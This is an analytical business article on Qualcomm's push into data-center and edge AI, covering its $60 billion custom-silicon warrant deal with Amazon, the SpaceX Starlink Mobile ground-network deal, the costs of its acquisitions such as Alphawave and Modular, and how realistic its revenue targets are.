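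The warrant itself gives Amazon no voting or other shareholder rights. If Amazon bought all 25 million shares, they would equal about 2.3% of the 1.07 billion shares Qualcomm had outstanding in early November.

The Next Web's *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (2026) describes Amazon as being paid in equity to become a customer. That is fair, but the payment is modest unless Qualcomm's shares rise a lot. If Amazon spent the full $60 billion, the warrant would amount to a 1.6% discount with Qualcomm's shares at $200 and a 5.8% discount at $300. Below $161.26, it would save Amazon nothing. AMD gave OpenAI a much more generous warrant in 2025, with an exercise price of one cent a share.

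Reuters' *Qualcomm, Amazon to develop custom chips for AI data centers* (2026) reports that some investors question chipmakers' practice of giving customers equity. One reason for concern is that an order is weaker evidence of a good product if the seller has paid for it. In this case, though, a discount of a few percent probably would not persuade Amazon to buy chips it did not want.

The warrant will also reduce Qualcomm's reported revenue, because American accounting rules generally require a seller to deduct from revenue the value of equity it gives a customer. This might explain why Qualcomm reported almost no revenue outside its main lines in the September quarter, after $165 million from its small segments in the June quarter. A ten-year right to buy a share at about the market price is typically worth at least a third of that price. The rights that vested in September were therefore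 worth roughly $200 million, enough to offset the small segments' sales for a quarter. But companies often spread such a deduction over later sales, so the match may be a coincidence.

If Amazon spent $60 billion over ten years, it would average $6 billion a year, more than Qualcomm's entire data-center target for fiscal 2027. Amazon is big enough to do this. The Star's *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon's own chip business was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year by the end of June. A chip business of that size also means Amazon has plenty of experience with custom chips and could manage without Qualcomm.

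### How custom silicon differs from a standard accelerator

Qualcomm designs a standard accelerator such as the AI200 at its own expense, owns the design and can sell the chip to anyone. With custom silicon, the customer decides what the chip should do and usually owns the parts it designed. The supplier typically keeps its reusable circuits, such as SerDes, and can put them in other customers' chips, but it can't sell the finished chip to anyone else.

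The customer usually pays for much of the development in advance and then pays a lower price per chip. The figures in this example are illustrative:

| | Standard accelerator | Custom chip |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $500 million | $500 million |
| Part paid by the customer | None | $400 million |
| Price per chip | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Production cost per chip | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Gross margin on each chip | 60% | 33% |
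| Supplier's profit on 200,000 chips | $700 million | $300 million |
| Supplier's profit on 50,000 chips | −$200 million | $0 |

The supplier therefore makes less money on a successful custom chip, but also loses less if the chip fails. The customer saves $4,000 a chip but pays $400 million up front, so it comes out ahead only if it needs more than 100,000 chips. It also has to pay its own engineers. This is why most buyers of custom AI chips are hyperscalers or other very large companies.

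The supplier's main risk is that the customer takes the next generation to a competitor or does more of the work itself. Qualcomm is already losing Apple's modem orders this way. Amazon has designed its own chips for years. Although the agreement covers several generations, the warrant rewards Amazon for staying but does not require it to.

It is unclear how much design work Qualcomm will do for Amazon. "Customized silicon" could mean a new chip designed for Amazon or a modified version of one of Qualcomm's accelerators. The purchases that count toward the warrant include server chips, technology, systems and manufacturing services. If Amazon mostly wants manufacturing services, it might hand over a finished design, and Qualcomm would arrange production and testing. Qualcomm would then pass much of the $60 billion on to the factories and memory makers and keep a thin profit.

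### Whether Amazon needs Modular

A company that sells a standard accelerator has to provide software for many customers with different models, while a hyperscaler that orders a custom chip knows which models it will run and often writes the software itself. Amazon already does this for its Trainium and Inferentia accelerators. Its Neuron software includes a compiler and lets engineers write their own kernels, so it overlaps with Mojo and MAX.

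The "technology" that counts toward the warrant could include software, but Qualcomm's announcement does not mention Modular. Amazon has a good reason to extend Neuron to any new chip, because its cloud customers could then move between its accelerators with fewer changes.

Modular would have a better chance if Amazon bought a modified version of Qualcomm's AI250 or AI300, because much of the software for the standard version would work on Amazon's. Amazon's cloud customers might also ask for MAX if they already use it on Nvidia's GPUs. But for now, the Amazon agreement is not evidence that buying Modular helped Qualcomm sell chips.

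### Alphawave's part in the agreement

The optical links will use Qualcomm's SerDes and optical signal processors, which came from Alphawave. The Star called the agreement a vote of confidence in the Alphawave business.

The custom chips probably draw on both Alphawave's custom-silicon business and Qualcomm's older teams, which have long experience designing low-power chips. Qualcomm also buys far more factory capacity than Alphawave did. Neither Amazon nor Qualcomm has said whether Amazon's chips will contain Qualcomm's Oryon CPU cores or Hexagon NPUs. If the chips contain neither, Qualcomm's older teams may be contributing less than Alphawave's.

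### Other customers for custom chips

Amazon is the only custom-silicon customer that Qualcomm is known to have named. In April 2026, Qualcomm (2026) said that a custom-silicon project for "a leading hyperscaler" was on track for its first shipments. The investor-site article *Qualcomm targets AI data center chips with December quarter hyperscaler ramp* dates those shipments to the December 2026 quarter and describes the project as covering several generations. As of early December, neither Qualcomm nor the customer appears to have announced that shipments had begun.

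This customer could be Amazon, since the two projects sound alike. But Qualcomm did not name it in April, so any report that it is Amazon, TikTok's founder ByteDance or another company is unconfirmed. In June, Qualcomm's data-center chief, Tony Pialis, said his team had won two hyperscaler deals, but that does not establish whether this customer is Amazon, which could be one of the two or a third.

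A complex AI chip usually takes two years or more to design, then several more months to produce and test. If Pialis's team won the first deal after December 2025 and ships the chip by the end of 2026, the customer probably handed over a largely finished design. Qualcomm would earn less from that than from designing a whole chip, though it could take on more of the work in later generations.

Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS* counts Amazon as the third top hyperscaler to publicly support Qualcomm's data-center business, after Microsoft and Meta. However, those two plan to use Qualcomm's own products. Microsoft's cloud is to deploy an accelerator with High Bandwidth Compute, and Meta is working with Qualcomm on several generations of the C1000 CPU. Qualcomm is also one of three chipmakers that signed memoranda to supply the European Union's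 planned AI "gigafactories", according to The Next Web, but only about €1 billion was committed to that program in September.

### SpaceX's mobile network on the ground

Qualcomm's main connectivity partnership of 2026 is with SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites provide internet access. On November 4, Qualcomm announced that it would supply chips and software for the ground-based network of Starlink Mobile, a U.S. phone service. SpaceX plans to start building the network in 2027 and to install equipment at tens of thousands of sites over the life of the agreement, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Qualcomm wins Starlink Mobile infrastructure deal as SpaceX advances terrestrial network*.

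Base stations on the ground give a satellite phone service more capacity where many people live. If one satellite beam covers a circle 50 kilometers across, everyone in that circle shares the same radio frequencies. Base stations that each cover a circle 2 kilometers across can reuse those frequencies about 600 times in the same area. Satellites remain useful in remote places, where there are too few customers to pay for a base station.

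SpaceX will use Qualcomm's Dragonwing QRU100 and QDU100, according to WebWire's *SpaceX Selects Qualcomm to Accelerate Starlink Mobile’s Nationwide 5G Network*. When someone downloads a video, the base station's digital unit adds error-correcting bits to the data and prepares it for transmission. This stage is called Layer 1. The radio unit then sends the signal through dozens of small antennas, a technique called massive MIMO. It adjusts the timing at each antenna so the waves reinforce each other at the phone and mostly cancel out elsewhere. This lets the station send different data to several phones at once on the same frequency.

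Qualcomm is supplying the radio chips, Layer 1 software and accelerators for the digital units, as Tomás (2026) explains in *Qualcomm details SpaceX deal, sees revenue contribution from 2027*. The accelerators speed up radio calculations and are not a version of the AI200. The companies described the deal as a step toward "AI-native 6G infrastructure", according to Morningstar's *SpaceX Partners With Qualcomm to Accelerate Wireless Ambitions* (2026), but 6G networks are still years away.

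None of the companies Qualcomm bought in 2025 and 2026 has a known role in the SpaceX agreement. Qualcomm had been developing base station chips for years, and the deal gives that business a large customer. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Taps Qualcomm for Starlink Mobile's U.S. Ground Network* (2026) reports that Qualcomm called the deal its largest 5G initiative, presumably not counting phones.

The companies did not disclose the price. If SpaceX built 30,000 sites and each needed $20,000 of Qualcomm's chips and software, Qualcomm would receive $600 million over several years, or 1% of the Amazon ceiling. The real figure could be several times higher or lower. Qualcomm expects the first revenue in 2027 and will probably report it under IoT, which includes networking equipment. This revenue would not represent growth in AI chips.

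## How the purchases fit together, what they cost and what they have earned

A manufacturer that runs AI in both its factory machines and a data center might need the full range of hardware and software that Qualcomm has been assembling, though neither Amazon nor SpaceX does. For such a manufacturer, the device purchases already work together, but the data-center purchases mostly do not yet, and very little connects the two groups.

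| Company | What it added | Price | Payment | Known retention terms | Product combined with Qualcomm's technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Impulse | Tools for training small models | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None | Yes, in the software for Arduino's boards |
| MovianAI | Generative AI researchers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None | None named |
| Autotalks | Radio chips for cars | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None | Planned for Snapdragon Digital Chassis |
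| Arduino | Boards and a large user community | Undisclosed | Probably cash | None | Yes, UNO Q and VENTUNO Q |
| Alphawave | Links between chips, custom silicon | $2.3 billion | Mostly shares | Four-year condition on some executives' shares | Planned, including the C1000 CPU |
| Ventana | RISC-V server cores | Undisclosed, under $1.1 billion | Probably cash | None | None announced |
| Modular | Compiler and serving software | $3.1 billion at closing | Mostly shares | Four-year condition on some executives' shares | Partly: it runs on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra |

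The payment entries for Arduino and Ventana are inferences. Qualcomm issued $1.9 billion of stock for acquisitions in the nine months to June 2026, and about $1.8 billion of that was for Alphawave, which leaves little for the other acquisitions.

Arduino and Edge Impulse have a joint product on sale. The two most expensive purchases have produced much less so far, partly because a server processor takes years to develop, while a new circuit board takes months. Arduino had also designed the UNO Q with Qualcomm before the purchase.

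### From an Arduino board to a Qualcomm server

Suppose a developer at a bottling company wants a camera to spot damaged bottles and a larger model to work out what is damaging them. The camera's board runs a small image model. Each time the model finds a damaged bottle, the board sends a short text record to a data center with the time, the machine and the type of damage. If the bottling line fills 700,000 bottles a day and one in a thousand is damaged, that makes 700 records, or perhaps 21,000 tokens. Once a day, the larger model, a language model, reads the records and writes a report.

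| Step | What the developer would use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph bottles and label the pictures | UNO Q and Edge Impulse | Working |
| Train the small model and run it on the board | Edge Impulse and App Lab | Working |
| Move to a module for mass production | SECO or Toradex module with the VENTUNO Q's type of processor | Announced; not available at the August launch |
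| Send the text to a data center | Ordinary internet connection | Working |
| Run the language model on a Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Modular's MAX or Qualcomm's older software | Working, though MAX may still be in trials |
| Run it on an AI200 | The same | Selected customers can test the card; MAX had run only GPT-2 on it by August |
| Run it on an AI250 | The same | Planned |
| Use the same Mojo code on the board's AI hardware and the server's | Mojo | Missing: no announced support for the board's chip |

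The developer could build most of this system today, but the steps that work give them little technical reason to buy Qualcomm's products for both ends. The board sends plain text, which a model on an Nvidia GPU could process just as well, and the server would accept the same text from a competitor's board.

Sending information back to the board would make better use of the whole range. A large model in the data center could label new photographs, Edge Impulse could retrain the small model on them, and Foundries.io, which Qualcomm bought in 2024, could send the update to every camera. All of these parts exist in some form, but Qualcomm does not appear to have announced a product that connects them, so the developer would have to do it.

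Shared Mojo code would let the developer write a new operation, such as a correction for glare on wet glass, once for both models. But Qualcomm would have to support a wide range of hardware. Chief executive Cristiano Amon told investors that the company's products run from under 2 milliwatts to about 200 kilowatts (Qualcomm (2026)), a roughly 100-million-fold range. The smallest chips may not have enough memory to run MAX.

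### Where the software tools overlap

Edge Impulse and Modular overlap very little, because most of Edge Impulse's work ends once a model exists, and Modular's software starts with a finished model. Their typical models also differ greatly in size. The pump model in the earlier example takes up 33 kilobytes, while the larger Gemma 4 model that Modular ran on Qualcomm's card takes up about 60 gigabytes, almost 2 million times as much.

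AI Hub, Qualcomm's older service for adapting models to its chips, overlaps with Edge Impulse and MAX. It can shrink a model and prepare it for a device, as Edge Impulse does, and it translates finished models for particular chips, as MAX does. The overlap with MAX will grow as Modular adds support for Snapdragon, because developers will then have two ways to install a finished model on a Qualcomm laptop.

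The duplication is most obvious in the data center, where Qualcomm's older software and MAX both run on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, at about the same speed for one version of Gemma 4. If Qualcomm keeps both, its engineers will have to tune and test each important model twice on every new accelerator, but if it drops the older software, existing customers will have to move off it. Keeping AI Hub as the website developers visit and having MAX do the translation behind it would be a reasonable compromise. Qualcomm does not appear to have said which tools it will retire.

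### The total cost

Alphawave, Modular and the seven smaller businesses that Qualcomm bought in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 cost about $7 billion:

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Alphawave, accounting price | 2.3 |
| Seven other businesses | 1.1 |
| Modular, value at closing | 3.1 |
| Subtotal | 6.5 |
| Alphawave executives' shares that Qualcomm counts as pay | 0.3 |
| Alphawave's convertible bonds, minus its cash | 0.2 |
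| Total | 7.0 |

The table adds the Alphawave executives' pay because the Modular figure already includes the equivalent shares. It leaves out the reported $300 million for Modular's employees, which may overlap with other items.

It also leaves out the purchases Qualcomm completed in fiscal 2025. In the nine months to June 2025, Qualcomm spent $711 million in cash on all acquisitions and other investments. If it paid cash for Edge Impulse, MovianAI and Autotalks and completed all three purchases in that period, together they cost less than $711 million.

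Qualcomm can afford $7 billion. The sum is about 16% of its fiscal 2026 revenue, and the company returned $11.7 billion to shareholders that year through buybacks and dividends, according to Prior (2026), in *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater*. The purchases did not noticeably dilute shareholders. Qualcomm issued about 29 million shares for Alphawave and Modular, but because it also spent $6.8 billion on buybacks in nine months, its shares outstanding fell slightly, from 1,074 million in September 2025 to 1,070 million in November 2026. In effect, it paid for much of both companies in cash.

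Qualcomm recorded $2.9 billion of the $3.4 billion accounting price for Alphawave and the seven smaller businesses as goodwill. It assigned $2.3 billion of that goodwill to Data Center, a business that was losing money.

### Data-center revenue and losses

The group of small segments that includes Data Center had $165 million in revenue in the June 2026 quarter and lost $214 million before tax, so it spent about $2.30 for every dollar of revenue.

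| $ million | June 2025 quarter | June 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 54 | 165 |
| Costs | 64 | 379 |
| Loss before tax | 10 | 214 |

The group's revenue tripled in a year, but its costs rose almost sixfold. The group also includes Qualcomm's government business, so these are not exact figures for Data Center. The true loss is probably larger, because Qualcomm excludes share-based pay and some acquisition costs from its segment results.

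A loss at this stage does not show that the purchases failed, because Qualcomm is paying engineers to design accelerators and CPUs that it will not sell in quantity until 2027 and 2028. In its investor-day slides, the company describes this spending as investment ahead of revenue. But at the June quarter's rate, the losses would come to about $860 million a year, more than a third of what it paid for Alphawave.

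Data Center's losses may soon be harder for outsiders to see, because the business is now part of Qualcomm's much larger chip segment. Qualcomm could report data-center revenue separately without disclosing the costs.

### The growth the targets require

At its November 2024 investor day, Qualcomm set a target of $22 billion in revenue outside handsets for fiscal 2029, all of it from cars and IoT. It set no target for data centers. In June 2026, Qualcomm (2026) raised the total to $40 billion, and data centers account for most of the increase. This table compares the new targets with fiscal 2026 revenue, for which the data-center figure is an estimate from Qualcomm's slides.

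| Business | Fiscal 2026, $ billion | Fiscal 2029 target, $ billion | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive | 6.0 | 10 | 19% |
| IoT | 7.1 | More than 14 | 25% |
| Data center | About 0.3 | More than 15 | About 270% |
| Total outside handsets | About 13.4 | 40 | 44% |

Automotive revenue grew much faster than 19% in fiscal 2026, so that target looks achievable. IoT revenue grew only 8% and would have to grow much faster to meet its target. Arduino and Edge Impulse could help by bringing in industrial customers, but board sales alone are far too small to raise growth enough.

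The data-center target requires a 17-fold increase in fiscal 2027, to $5 billion, and then a tripling over two years. EconoTimes reported in November that Qualcomm still expected the $5 billion and more than 60% growth outside handsets. On a base of $13.4 billion, 60% growth is about $8 billion, and data centers would supply $4.7 billion of that. Cars and IoT would have to grow by about 25% to supply the rest, roughly their combined growth rate in fiscal 2026.

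Qualcomm forecast more than $650 million of data-center revenue for the December 2026 quarter, above the $539 million analysts had expected. Some reports, including HWSW's *Intel-szindrómában szenved a Qualcomm* (2026) and Wheatley's, give $650 million as revenue for the September quarter. This can't be right, because Qualcomm's results leave only $356 million for Data Center and everything else outside its main lines in all of fiscal 2026.

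Even $650 million would leave $4.35 billion for the other three quarters. If revenue rose by the same percentage each time, it would have to grow 46% a quarter:

| Quarter | Revenue needed, $ billion |
|---|---|
| December 2026 (forecast) | 0.65 |
| March 2027 | 0.95 |
| June 2027 | 1.39 |
| September 2027 | 2.02 |
| Fiscal 2027 | 5.0 |

AMD's data-center GPU business has grown this fast, bringing in more than $400 million in the last quarter of 2023 and more than $5 billion in 2024. But AMD was selling a standard product to many customers. *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test* (Prior, 2026) attributes most of Qualcomm's $5 billion target to two large cloud companies. If each planned to spend $2 billion and one delayed half its order until the next fiscal year, Qualcomm would miss the target by 20%.

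Qualcomm began shipping AI processors for cloud data centers in October, Prior reports. These are probably custom chips, since the AI200 reached only selected customers in November. Amon says the problem is supply, not demand, and told analysts that with more supply "I would probably be doing better", Wheatley reports. He also mentioned a new optical-link deal with an unnamed hyperscaler. Qualcomm's results for the December quarter, due on February 2, 2027, will be the first real test of the forecast.

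The $15 billion target is harder to judge because it probably depends on products that nobody outside Qualcomm has tested. It would be about 1.5% of the market of more than $1 trillion that Qualcomm expects in 2029, and the company produced part of that estimate itself. Even for such a small share, the market's size is weak evidence that customers will choose Qualcomm.

### Revenue and profit

Even if Qualcomm meets its revenue targets, profit could disappoint. The chip segment's pretax margin fell from 29% to 24% in the September 2026 quarter as manufacturing, packaging and memory costs rose. Prior reports that Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst, called the margin outlook "lousy". Finance chief Akash Palkhiwala expects the gross margin, which deducts only the cost of making the products, to recover to 48–50% by the March quarter.

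Custom chips should lower Qualcomm's gross margin but raise its operating margin, which also takes research and overhead into account. In the June 2026 quarter, each $100 of revenue in the main chip segment left $48 after production costs. Research, sales and administration took $22 of that, leaving $26. A custom chip might leave only $35 after production costs. But if the customer pays for most of the design work, Qualcomm's other costs might be only $5, leaving $30. (The figures for the custom chip are illustrative.)

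Whether large customers keep ordering matters more than the price of the companies. If Data Center's annual sales reached $15 billion with an operating margin of 20%, it would earn $3 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of all the purchases in a little over two years. If sales stalled at $2 billion with the same margin, it would take more than 17 years.

### What AMD and Nvidia bought

Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of high-speed networking equipment, for about $7 billion in 2020, roughly what Qualcomm has spent on all the purchases in the cost table. Mellanox had revenue of about $1.3 billion in 2019, and Nvidia's networking revenue reached about $13 billion in its fiscal 2025. Much of that growth came from the AI boom, which Nvidia could not have counted on in 2020.

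Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox is the obvious model for Qualcomm's purchase of Alphawave, but Nvidia started from a much stronger position. It already sold large numbers of data-center GPUs, and many customers connected them with Mellanox equipment, so it could sell both to the same buyers from the first day. Qualcomm bought Alphawave's connectivity technology before it had many accelerators to connect.

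AMD is a closer comparison because it was also trying to catch up with Nvidia. It bought the networking company Pensando for $1.9 billion in 2022, the compiler company Nod.ai in 2023, the AI developer Silo AI for $665 million in 2024 and the server maker ZT Systems for $4.9 billion in 2025. Like Qualcomm, AMD was buying the hardware and software that surround the accelerator. It kept ZT's designers and sold the factories because it wanted to design whole racks without competing with the companies that build them.

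AMD put Nod.ai's compiler engineers to work on software for its own chips. Qualcomm has promised that Modular will keep optimizing for competitors' chips, which is harder to do. Nvidia made a similar promise on a smaller scale in 2024, when it bought Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs among users. Run:ai planned to open-source its software so that it could support other companies' chips.

### A plan or a series of bets

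Amon told investors in June that Qualcomm had followed "a submarine strategy", quietly "collecting assets" until it had enough to enter the data-center market. GSMA Intelligence's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026* (2026) also treats the data-center effort, Modular and robotics as parts of one strategy that goes well beyond Qualcomm's traditional business.

The sequence of products supports this account. Alphawave's links came first because they were nearly ready and could bring in hyperscalers as customers. Custom chips use the same links and let the customer pay for much of the development. Both give Qualcomm revenue and experience while it finishes its own accelerators and CPUs, and Modular's software should make those accelerators and CPUs easier to adopt. Qualcomm also put the heads of Alphawave and Modular in charge of its wider data-center and AI software work, which it would have had little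 reason to do if it only wanted their sales.

There is also good evidence that Qualcomm developed the plan as it went. It had no data-center revenue target in November 2024, five months before it disclosed its interest in Alphawave. Alphawave had supplied Qualcomm for years under its chief executive, Tony Pialis, but he said High Bandwidth Compute was what he was "most pleasantly surprised to find" when he joined Qualcomm. His surprise suggests the two companies had not designed their main technologies to fit together, though secrecy could also explain it.

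Several deals also make sense without any common plan. Qualcomm first tried to buy Autotalks in 2023 to strengthen its car business. Ventana gives it an alternative to Arm whether or not it succeeds in data centers. Qualcomm says it made more than 35 strategic acquisitions in about five years, enough that managers can pick out a few afterwards and tell a convincing story about them.

SemiAccurate's remark that none of the current data-center hardware is "intrinsically Qualcomm" fits this view. The investor blogger yogesh002 goes further in *Qualcomm QCOM deepdive*, writing that Qualcomm has "zero track record" of shipping data-center chips at scale and that the software is unproven. The first point is a little too harsh, given the Cloud AI 100 and Alphawave's link chips, but neither had sales close to the new targets.

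The data-center purchases seem more planned than the acquisitions as a whole. Alphawave, Modular and Qualcomm's own processors each need something the others provide, though Qualcomm may have worked this out gradually. Arduino and Edge Impulse form a second group that works well without the data-center purchases. Modular is the only purchase that could link the two groups technically, but its software does not yet support the AI hardware on Arduino's boards.
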